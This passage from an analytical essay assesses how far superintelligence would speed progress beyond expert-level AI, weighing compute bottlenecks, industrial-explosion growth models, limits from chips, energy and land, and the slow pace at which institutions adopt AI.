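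Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why earlier searches could overlook such a pattern. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features someone chose in advance. Human experts notice other oddities, but they can't read billions of sequences. The agents eased this shortage of expert attention mainly because there were so many of them. Noticing a repeat in DNA doesn't take superhuman insight, as Mojica's work on CRISPR showed.

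Finding out what the system does has been much slower. The team's experiments showed that the repeats produce distinct short RNA molecules. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably do something important. But the preprint did not show that the enzyme was active, and more than three weeks after the announcement, Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) still described the function as unknown. Three weeks is a short time in biology, but it is about 25 times as long as the search took.

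The credit is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research contains essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had shared its research with Claude. Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't access them. Mestre doesn't claim the company deliberately took his work. He thinks it likelier that people guided the search more than "autonomous discovery" implies. If so, the 21.5 hours leave out some of the human thinking behind the result, and the result is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. Recul quotes another biologist, Ilya Finkelstein, who considers such systems very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them.

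AlphaFold is the best example of AI replacing experiments on a large scale. Measuring the shape of a single protein could take months or years. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 measured shapes, and by 2022 it had predicted more than 200 million. For many purposes, biologists no longer need to measure the shape. But saving six months on a twelve-year drug project shortens it by only about 4%. A chemist can use the shape to see where a molecule might attach, but not to tell whether blocking the protein will make a patient better. AlphaFold removed one bottleneck, so the others now take up a larger share of drug development time.

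AlphaFold also needed a huge collection of answers to the same kind of question. Nobody has a comparable collection for whether a new drug will help patients, because companies have tested far fewer drugs in people and haven't published all the failures. A superintelligence might need far fewer examples than AlphaFold did, but current AI gives only limited support for this. Language models train on trillions of words, whereas children learn to speak from well under a hundred million. After training, though, a model can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples, so we can't infer from the comparison with children how well a much better system would learn from scarce data.

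### Experiments that run on chips

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine in how much it depends on experiments. It needs no cells or patients, but the surest way to find out whether a new training method works is to train a model with it, which takes computing power. AI researchers could think much harder about which experiments to run, but nobody knows how far this would make up for a shortage of chips.

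Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They wanted to know whether AI could keep improving itself at an accelerating pace with a fixed stock of chips. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

constant × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

Here K is the computing power for research, L is the amount of thinking by people and AI, and F combines the two with an elasticity of substitution σ. As in Benjamin Jones's model, φ measures how past progress affects new progress. λ is at most 1, and is lower the more that researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.

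Suppose AI can do everything human AI researchers do, so better algorithms also mean more AI researchers. If σ is above 1, the AI researchers' thinking can replace computing power, and progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on F, and progress explodes only if φ is greater than 1. They find such a high φ implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers and no help from AI.

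σ measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. If researchers become more expensive relative to computing power, companies will buy more computing power per researcher, and the higher σ is, the more they will buy. With a σ of 2.58, for example, a doubling of the relative cost of researchers leads companies to use six times as much computing power per researcher. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

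| What researchers combine with their own thinking | Estimated σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments nearly as large as the best models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for goods that can't replace each other at all, such as left and right shoes. At zero, more thinking adds nothing without more experiments. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, if researchers accounted for half of the cost of research, an unlimited number of them with the same chips could at most double the research effort. At 2.58, adding researchers could increase the research effort without limit.

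These opposite results come from the same history. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, which looks like easy substitution. But the best models also grew much larger. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the best model needs a hundred times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Whitfill and Wu find that the price of these experiments rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power, which suggests that thinking was a poor substitute for large experiments.

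The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second version's estimate, because it makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year. The assumption also puts training computing power on both sides of the equation, which helps to explain why the second version accounts for 98% of the variation. The first version relies less on this assumption. But if the first version were correct, adding training computing power to the equation shouldn't have changed the result, and the result changed completely.

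More recent papers haven't settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and the computing power for training and running models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves limits on experiments to future research. The companies could make a much better estimate, because they know how much computing power each project used.

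The most interesting part of Whitfill and Wu's model for superintelligence may be x, a number that represents how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a training run a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, x is 1,000, and the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Researchers already extrapolate this way, but some methods that help small models fail in large ones. Whitfill and Wu keep x constant, which assumes that AI is no better at extrapolating than people are. A superintelligence that could learn as much from runs a tenth of the present size could do ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Expert-level AI systems that extrapolated only as well as today's researchers would need ten times as many chips to do the same, however many systems there were.

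## How fast machines, chips and energy supply could grow

Where AI can't find a way around a shortage of chips, laboratories or electricity, someone has to build more capacity. If expert-level AI could double the world's stock of machines every year with existing technology, physical bottlenecks would ease quickly, and superintelligence would mainly bring the gains sooner. If existing technology allows only slow growth, better designs from superintelligence would be worth far more.

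### The time a machine needs to copy itself

Suppose a stock of machines needs T years of its own output to produce a copy of itself. If all the output goes into copies, the stock grows at a yearly rate of

1/T − w,

where w is the fraction that wears out each year. With T at 2 years and 10% wear, growth can't exceed 40% a year. If only a share s of the output goes into copies, the first term falls to s/T. These rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate, and a stock growing at a rate of 1 doubles in about eight months.

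Engineers have measured the energy payback time of solar panels, which is how long a panel takes to generate the energy used to make it. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an essay by a software engineer, puts it at about a year. The essay concludes that an economy running only on solar power could not grow by more than 100% a year without using less electricity per unit of output. With continuous compounding the limit is about 170%, because panels finished in January help to make the panels finished in June. Both limits assume that all the electricity goes into making panels. If only a quarter does, the limit with compounding is 28% a year.

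Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the best solar panels in sunny deserts already generate as much energy as was used to make them in about two thirds of a year. He added that such estimates divide the energy used to build the panel factory over five or ten years of production. An industry that doubles every year has to recover most of that energy much sooner, so its panels take longer than the estimates suggest to make up for the energy used.

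New machines also don't start work at once. If the average delay between making the materials and using the finished machine is L years, the growth rate g, ignoring wear, solves

g = e^(−gL) / T.

The table gives the resulting doubling times.

| Time a machine needs to copy itself | No delay | Six-month delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
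| 5 weeks | 24 days | 3 months | 7 months |

Machines that copy themselves in five weeks are about ten times as productive as machines that take a year. With a two-year construction delay, that tenfold improvement speeds up growth only 2.6-fold. A superintelligence that designed much better machines would therefore speed up growth much less than it improved the machines, unless it could also shorten construction.

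### What US industry could do with free labour

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made this calculation for a whole economy. His 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that Leontief's 1945 projection of how much steel the US would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. That projection covered one commodity over five years, so it is weak evidence that the method would work for an economy that doubles every year.

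The tables date from 2017 and cover 398 industries. For each one, Binder works out the materials and services that a dollar of output uses up, the wear on equipment and buildings, and the capital the industry needs. If nobody consumes anything, output has only three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the output of every industry, A the inputs used up, D the replacement of worn-out capital, B the capital required, and g the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the mix of industries that maximizes g. With a single industry, if each dollar of annual output requires 75 cents of capital, uses up 50 cents of inputs and wears out 5 cents of capital, the remaining 45 cents can expand the capital by 60% a year.

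Binder starts with free labour and adds complications one at a time.

| Each row keeps the assumptions above it | Doubling time at present operating hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace workers, at a cost | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
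| Equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings six months | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder's main result is that physical output could double roughly every year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out capital. If people could manufacture workers too, they would have a reason to reinvest much more. Binder assumes no superintelligence and no new technology beyond the AI and robots. But he assumes that machines can do every job in production, which is more than expert-level AI can do.

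The cost of those machines matters more than Binder's summary suggests. In his tables, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time at present operating hours from 1.2 to 2.1 years, though he writes that it would not significantly change the growth rate. His central case assumes a $30,000 robot body and a $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, that does the work of about 130 people. The figure of 130 relies on an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, and the plausible range for that estimate spans four orders of magnitude. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing per worker as Binder assumes, the server would replace one or two people and take nearly five years to earn back its price. In a forum reply under the name djbinder, he agrees that a thousandfold higher computing cost could seriously slow growth, though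 he expects falling prices to solve this before long.

The yearly doubling also applies only after the economy has shifted toward machinery and construction. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and construction 20% instead of 5%. Binder modelled the change from the present economy and found that electricity generation would take about four years to double (19% growth a year) and another two to double again (41% a year). China's electricity output grew by about 14% a year between 2004 and 2007, and South Korea's stock of physical capital by about 13% a year at its peak. So for the first few years, Binder's automated economy would expand its power supply only somewhat faster than the fastest human economies have.

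Vasco Grilo, a blogger who shared an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because the calculation assumes that investors always choose the fastest-growing mix and that every factory can expand in proportion. It's still useful evidence against the idea that steel mills and machine tools are inherently too slow for such rapid growth. Similar calculations for other rich countries give doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years, excluding Ireland and the UK, whose data are unreliable.

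### Faster growth with methods people already know

Today's factories suit a world in which workers are expensive and capital is cheap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks what would change if the opposite were true. An automated firm needs no offices, canteens or payroll departments, and he considers this the most certain saving. The firm could also bring its average plants closer to the standard of its best, and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the stock of machines doubles every year, a machine designed to last 30 years would be a negligible fraction of that stock for most of its life.

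Finally, it could go back to older production methods. Over the past seventy years, manufacturers have mostly replaced workers with more and better machinery. This raises output per worker but requires more capital per tonne of steel. With robots doing the work for about 8% of a human wage, a 1947 mill with many workers and little machinery could beat a modern one. Binder's model selects the cheapest production method for each of 97 comparable goods from tables dating from 1947 to 2017.

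With all these changes, his central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. He acknowledges that several of the inputs are little more than guesses, and his fastest cases assume that nobody waits for a permit. But none of the changes requires a new scientific idea. Competent engineers could work out how to run a 1947 steel mill with robots, so even this faster growth would not require superintelligence.

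### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also consider what new technology might add. Their *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, divides the process into three stages.

| Stage | Estimated speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | A single, roughly tenfold rise in output | Differences between average and excellent workers and firms |
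| Robots build robots | Doubling in about a year at first | Value of factory output compared with factory capital, and robot prices compared with wages |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Doubling in days or weeks | How fast small animals multiply |

In the first stage, people do physical work under AI direction, as Shulman also expects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three rough estimates: better instructions make workers twice as productive, better management makes firms three times as productive, and former office workers double the manual workforce. This stage only needs AI that is good at cognitive work, so it could come early.

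The tenfold figure looks much too high, because existing equipment probably couldn't support anything like ten times today's output. Binder cites data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces only about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close about a third of the gap between strong and weak plants. More workers also need more machines, steel and electricity. Running existing plants day and night, with normal maintenance, raises Binder's maximum growth rate by only about 40%.

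For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar cite US manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (printed as billions in their note). At that rate, factories would need about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less by assuming that "superhumanly smart and motivated AIs" would run the factories two to four times as productively. Yet in the comments on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson says the analysis assumes AI at the level of top humans "but nothing stronger". Without superhuman AIs running the factories, the same method gives about two years.

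Their other method compares a robot's price, about $100,000, with the $240,000 of work it could do in a year, so the robot would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because new factories are expensive and building them quickly costs more. They then halve it because AI removes the cost of human engineers and managers. They trust this method less. The note describes the initial doubling time both as about a year and as "a few years".

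All these figures assume that every robot and factory is used to make more robots and factories. Davidson points out in the comments that if people kept consuming 80% of output, the doublings would take five times as long. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each at times doubled about every two years. Another commenter objects that solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them, so a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year. If that energy continuously goes into making new panels, this range allows doubling times from eight months to almost three years, so the objection rules out a yearly doubling for the worst panels but not for the best.

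Growth then speeds up as people and machines learn from experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before robots become half as expensive to make, which halves the next doubling time. Suppose this takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three then take 1.5 years in total, the three after that 9 months, and so on. These times add up to no more than 6 years, by which point the formula gives infinitely many robots, so some physical limit has to end the acceleration before then.

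Davidson and Hadshar estimate that sunlight could power about a billion times as many humanoid robots as exist today, which leaves room for 30 doublings and a final doubling time of a few hours. But robots are a new product, while power plants and steel mills are already widespread. If the whole economy can grow only a hundredfold, it has fewer than seven doublings left, and the same rate of learning would cut a one-year doubling time to about three months. They admit that other kinds of capital may improve more slowly than robots and slow overall growth.

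### What superhuman designs could add

The third stage most clearly needs superhuman design. It would use tiny machines to build things atom by atom, which Forethought has since called "atomically precise manufacturing" in *When will AI transform the physical world?*. The argument for speed is that smaller things copy themselves faster. Under good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Binder's third part similarly cites an engineer who calculated that a machine shop one fifth the normal size could double its capital in about five weeks, because most industrial processes run faster when everything is smaller.

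Fruit flies show that something with a brain can multiply this quickly, but they can't do industrial work. In reply to a critic, Davidson withdrew his description of the biological figures as an upper bound. He wrote that a superintelligence might design something that multiplies faster than anything evolution has produced, but that machines as simple as flies might be unable to rebuild an economy. Nobody has a working design from which to calculate a doubling time, so this estimate is far weaker than the ones for ordinary factories.

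Even if superintelligence could design machines that doubled every week, their value would depend on how quickly known methods could expand production. A hundredfold expansion takes between six and seven doublings. At Binder's four to eight months per doubling, known methods would need roughly two to four and a half years, while machines that doubled every week would need a month and a half. Superintelligence would therefore save a few years at most, less the time it took to develop and test the new machines. If known methods in practice took two years per doubling, it could save more than a decade. Superhuman designs would therefore be more valuable if sceptics are right to doubt that ordinary factories can multiply quickly, provided that these designs could avoid the same obstacles.

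Superintelligence could also learn more from experience with ordinary robots, and Davidson guesses that it would learn ten times as much from each unit built. If costs halve with every three doublings of production, this would cut every later doubling time by a little more than half. A commenter thinks the advantage would keep growing. Modern engineers can build a rope bridge that works the first time because they know physics and can measure precisely, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson partly accepts this, suggesting that humans might stop improving at some point while a superintelligence carried on. It is unclear whether such a plateau is within reach for factories, but this matters more for the value of superintelligence than the exact doubling time of the first robots.

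### Why chip makers expand slowly

Computing power for AI has already grown as fast as Binder's automated economy. Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the world's Nvidia chips doubled about every ten months between 2019 and 2024. This growth came from better chips and from manufacturers giving AI a larger share of their existing capacity, not from chip factories copying themselves. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said in 2023 that AI chips brought in 6% of its revenue. That share could double only four times before AI chips made up nearly all of its revenue. Further growth would then require better chips or more factories.

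Chip factories take years to build. TSMC began construction at Kumamoto in Japan in April 2022 and started mass production in December 2024. Its first plant in Arizona took about three and a half years. By contrast, Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average delay between committing materials and starting production is about half the construction time, or 16 months at Kumamoto. With that delay, chip factories that could earn back their cost in a year would still need about 16 months to double. Faster construction would help chip factories more than most industries.

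Data centres can be built much faster than the power supply for them. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, and brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not deliver enough electricity in time. Power plants that started operating in the US in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection about five years earlier. Much of that time goes on studies and paperwork, which expert-level AI could speed up if the authorities allowed it, but new transmission lines and transformers still have to be manufactured and installed.

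Shulman argues that chip makers could expand much faster than they do, and hold back mainly because building a new factory means risking a huge sum on future demand. In 2023, TSMC expected AI's share of its revenue to take five years to reach the teens. Shulman correctly thought this forecast was too low, and TSMC reported a share in the mid-teens for 2024. Yet its spending on new plant and equipment rose only from about $30 billion in 2023 to about $40 billion in 2025. This suggests that caution explained part of the slow expansion, but that the need for factories, specialised machines and trained staff would have limited it anyway.

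He also shows how much more buyers could pay for faster chip production. In 2022 TSMC had revenue of roughly $70 billion and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To recover the whole cost of that plant in one year, on top of its usual revenue, it would need to charge about 2.4 times as much. A $30,000 AI chip that could do the work of a professional earning $100 an hour would pay for itself in 300 hours. At 2.4 times the price, it would take a month of continuous work. Customers would pay that if the chip really could replace the professional. AI at roughly the expert level would be enough to remove the fear of weak demand, because buyers would only have to see that it was worth the price.

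Binder doubts that chips would hold back a fully automated economy, since they are a small part of the capital it needs and firms could offset long construction times by starting more factories. He adds that he hasn't examined the industry in detail, and that a broader category in his tables could hide a problem. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes how robots could eventually mine the materials, build the chip factories and run them. The chips would be used for better AI, which would design better robots. However good the AI becomes, this loop can't run faster than its slowest factory.

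### Minerals, fuel, land and waste heat

Metals look like a minor obstacle for the first few doublings. Copper is the most worrying metal that industry uses in bulk. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to mine ore with about 0.15% copper, which would take 3.3 times as much mining capital per tonne of copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take hundreds of times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though it makes the equipment somewhat bulkier. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed twenty times as much capital, the maximum growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year.

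Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion, and building one five times as large would take more than remains. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* replies that companies already make oil from coal and gas, though on a small scale. But burning coal on the scale needed would badly damage the climate. If solar panels with four hours of battery storage supplied all the energy, at the costs projected for 2030, the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 18. The same commenter says four hours of storage is far too little for reliable power, and more batteries would slow growth further. Cheaper storage is therefore one of the more valuable things a better inventor could contribute.

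Land limits the size of a solar-powered economy. A solar farm in a sunny place produces very roughly 20 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, so supplying all of it from solar farms would take around a million square kilometres, or 1% of the world's habitable land. Supplying a hundred times as much would take all the habitable land, unless people put panels in deserts and on the oceans or got more out of each watt.

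Nuclear power needs far less land but is limited by waste heat, which Shulman considers the hardest limit on Earth to engineer around. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is negligible. Using a hundred times as much energy would add about 4 watts per square metre, roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Solar panels add much less, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway.

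At one doubling a year, the economy would grow a hundredfold in less than seven years. Known methods could bring it close to these limits within a decade or two, and after that better designs would matter more than faster copying. Shulman calculates that capturing 5% to 10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth would supply about a million watts per person. An Nvidia H100, which he estimates has close to the computing power of a human brain, draws up to 700 watts, so this supply could run about 1,400 of them per person. A brain uses 20 watts, so hardware as efficient as the brain could run 50,000 minds per person on the same power, but there is no known method for building it.

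## Whether regulation and adoption would keep pace

The fastest factories in Binder's model multiply in months, partly because the model includes no permitting delays. In practice, governments have to allow a new technology, and firms, hospitals and schools have to learn to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades however capable AI becomes. If they are right, superintelligence could add little for a long time, because people would still be adopting expert-level AI.

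### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion spreads those products through society. In slides that share the title of their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption by individuals and later adaptation of organisations and laws.

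| Stage | How to measure progress | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Models can do things that they don't do reliably |
| Diffusion: early adoption | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some uses are dangerous |
| Diffusion: adaptation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

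Better AI helps with the first two stages. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it cannot overcome the barriers to diffusion, because most of them lie outside the AI. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. Slow diffusion also holds back innovation. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades.

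Radiology is Narayanan's most awkward case for AI optimists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists beat AI at any particular skill. If hospitals keep radiologists for other reasons, such as legal responsibility for the diagnosis, AI that reads X-rays even better would change little.

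### The precedent of electrification

The first factory owners to buy electric motors often replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This saved some fuel but left the factory's layout unchanged. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put everything on one floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This often required a new building, so owners whose old buildings still worked had little reason to switch quickly.

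Electric motors supplied about 5% of factory power in 1900 and 50% in 1920, and the largest productivity gains came in the 1920s, more than thirty years after the first motors. You On AI Field Guide's *The Electric Motor Transition* gives these figures and credits the economic historian Paul David with the comparison to computers. According to the IMF (2025), the historian Nicholas Crafts found that Britain's gains from steam were also slow, coming only after 1830.

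This history supports the bottleneck argument in one important respect. A much better motor in 1905 would have done little for a factory still built around a central shaft, and superintelligence might likewise do little for a firm that hasn't reorganised around expert-level AI. But the few such precedents differ. Krugman considers electrification a good precedent but would give equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which didn't depend on radical new technology, and the information technology boom, which ended disappointingly early.

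*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the comparison because earlier inventions helped people think and act, whereas AI does some of the thinking itself. An electric motor, for example, couldn't work out a better factory layout, and engineers spent years discovering one. Expert-level AI could propose many layouts in a day, so the delay from not knowing how to reorganise might shrink a lot. But some of the delay came from waiting for old buildings to wear out, and that would shrink only if the gains were large enough to justify abandoning them.

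### Fukuyama's water system

The political scientist Fukuyama argues in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that what limits growth today is the capacity to carry out plans in a world of scarce materials, trial and error, and politics, rather than a lack of intelligence. People collectively have more cognitive ability than ever before, he says.

Fukuyama recalls an engineer at a leading AI company who suggested that AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. He replies that people already know what a good water system looks like. But residents don't want to pay more for water, and the utility's workers fear losing their jobs to automation. Business owners don't want their streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama concludes that a superintelligence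 might understand these obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

The history of Phnom Penh's water supply suggests that he is right about the problem but too pessimistic about solving it. In 1993 the city's water authority served roughly a quarter of the population, and 72% of its water leaked away or went to people who didn't pay. A new director, Ek Sonn Chan, removed corrupt staff, installed meters and made powerful customers pay their bills. By about 2010 the authority supplied some 90% of the city around the clock and lost only about 6% of its water. Ek Sonn Chan did this with known technology, foreign aid and the backing of Cambodia's prime minister.

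Expert-level AI could do much of this work, including billing, finding leaks and spotting fraud. It couldn't supply the prime minister's backing, and it's not obvious that a superintelligence could either. A superintelligence might find a plan that more opponents would accept, but someone with authority would still have to adopt and enforce it.

### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Estimates of the share of organisations that use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine tenths. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses of every size whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that 25.0% now say yes, with more than 60% in computing and publishing. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses that paid for an AI product in September at over half,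 using data from the payments company Ramp, whose customers aren't typical of all businesses. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. The highest estimate comes from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which about a third of respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

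The Census figure is growing quickly. It rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. Part of the later rise came from a change in the question. In November 2025 the bureau broadened it from producing goods or services to any business function, which immediately raised the figure to about 18%. Since 19 October 2026 the form has asked about "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The term still means ordinary AI tools, so the 25% figure doesn't measure the use of superintelligence in the usual sense.

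Regulation doesn't seem to have kept AI out of medicine. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts AI use in health care and social assistance at 27.6% in early October, compared with 24.6% for all businesses. But most of this use may be mundane. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that surveys of doctors count transcribing dictated notes as AI use, and that in 2024 only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

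Individual workers have gone further than their employers in adopting AI, though few use it daily. Gallup found in August 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an estimate from another survey that workers spent 6.3% of all work hours using generative AI in May 2026 and that it saved them 2.2% of all work hours. The estimate for August 2024 was that they spent between 0.5% and 3.5% of hours using it, so the share of work time spent with AI has probably at least doubled in less than two years.

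The effects on profit and output are harder to find. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports McKinsey's survey, found that 80% of respondents who use AI at work say it has made them more productive, but only 37% say it has contributed to their organisation's operating profit. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, close to the 1.9% annual average from 1988 to 2022. *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes a few industries that use AI heavily, where output per worker is growing fast while payrolls shrink.

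### What these figures can show

AI could have raised productivity even though productivity growth has been ordinary. If workers had turned all the time they saved into extra output, the 2.2% would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. The surveys of firms are no more precise, since an executive can't easily tell a gain of 1% from none.

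The figure for profits is more informative. It stayed at 37% over a year in which AI models improved greatly and more companies used them widely. This suggests that something other than the quality of the models was holding most firms back. About 6% of respondents reported large effects on profit, and their organisations had typically redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines, which is consistent with the history of electrification. However, companies that reorganised well might already have been better managed. The survey also closed in early June, so it missed any benefit from the latest models.

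None of these figures measures how people would respond to far more capable systems. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the fair point that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. But the same institutions would have to adopt superintelligence, so their slowness is still relevant. Firms might also be slow because today's AI isn't good enough to be worth the trouble, in which case better AI would speed up adoption. Surveys of present use can't distinguish between these explanations.

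### Whole workers and new firms

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that firms would find it much easier to adopt AI that behaves like a remote colleague. It could read company documents, join meetings and ask questions, so the firm wouldn't have to redesign its work around a new tool. He expected many companies to skip the weaker systems. Firms that expect something better next year have good reason to delay reorganising, which could explain some of the slow adoption so far.

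An example from Narayanan and Kapoor's own guide supports him. OpenAI offered models that reason at length before answering for almost a year, but fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after the company released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to reason, so users didn't have to learn to make that choice themselves.

An AI colleague would still need access to files and someone to take the blame for its mistakes, and human recruits often take months to become useful. This reply to Narayanan and Kapoor also requires only a competent colleague, so expert-level AI would be enough. Superintelligence might learn a firm's unwritten habits faster, but some firms might adopt it more slowly because it would be harder to supervise. A manager can ask one expert to check another's work but would have nobody who could check a superintelligence's in the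 same way.

If existing firms won't change, new ones may replace them. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that almost all of the growth in labour productivity in American retail during the 1990s came from productive new shops replacing less productive ones that closed. A start-up with AI staff would have no old routines to change. But competition works only where customers can switch. Nobody can open a rival air traffic control system, and a city usually has one water utility. Expert-level AI would already give a new firm a large cost advantage over one staffed by human professionals, so superintelligence would matter most in markets where rivals also had AI.

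### Rival states and permissive jurisdictions

Strict rules in one country may not hold if another country grows rich or powerful by ignoring them. Suppose a permissive country produces 1% of the world's output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would produce as much as the rest of the world combined after about 20 years, or after about seven if its output doubled every year. Other governments would presumably relax their own rules or put pressure on the permissive country long before then.

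Governments don't always relax regulations that hold back a new technology. American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. Three decades later, farmers in the European Union grow hardly any, apart from one type of maize, mostly in Spain. The EU could do without these crops because the gains it gave up were modest and it could import modified animal feed. Giving up growth of 30% a year would be much harder.

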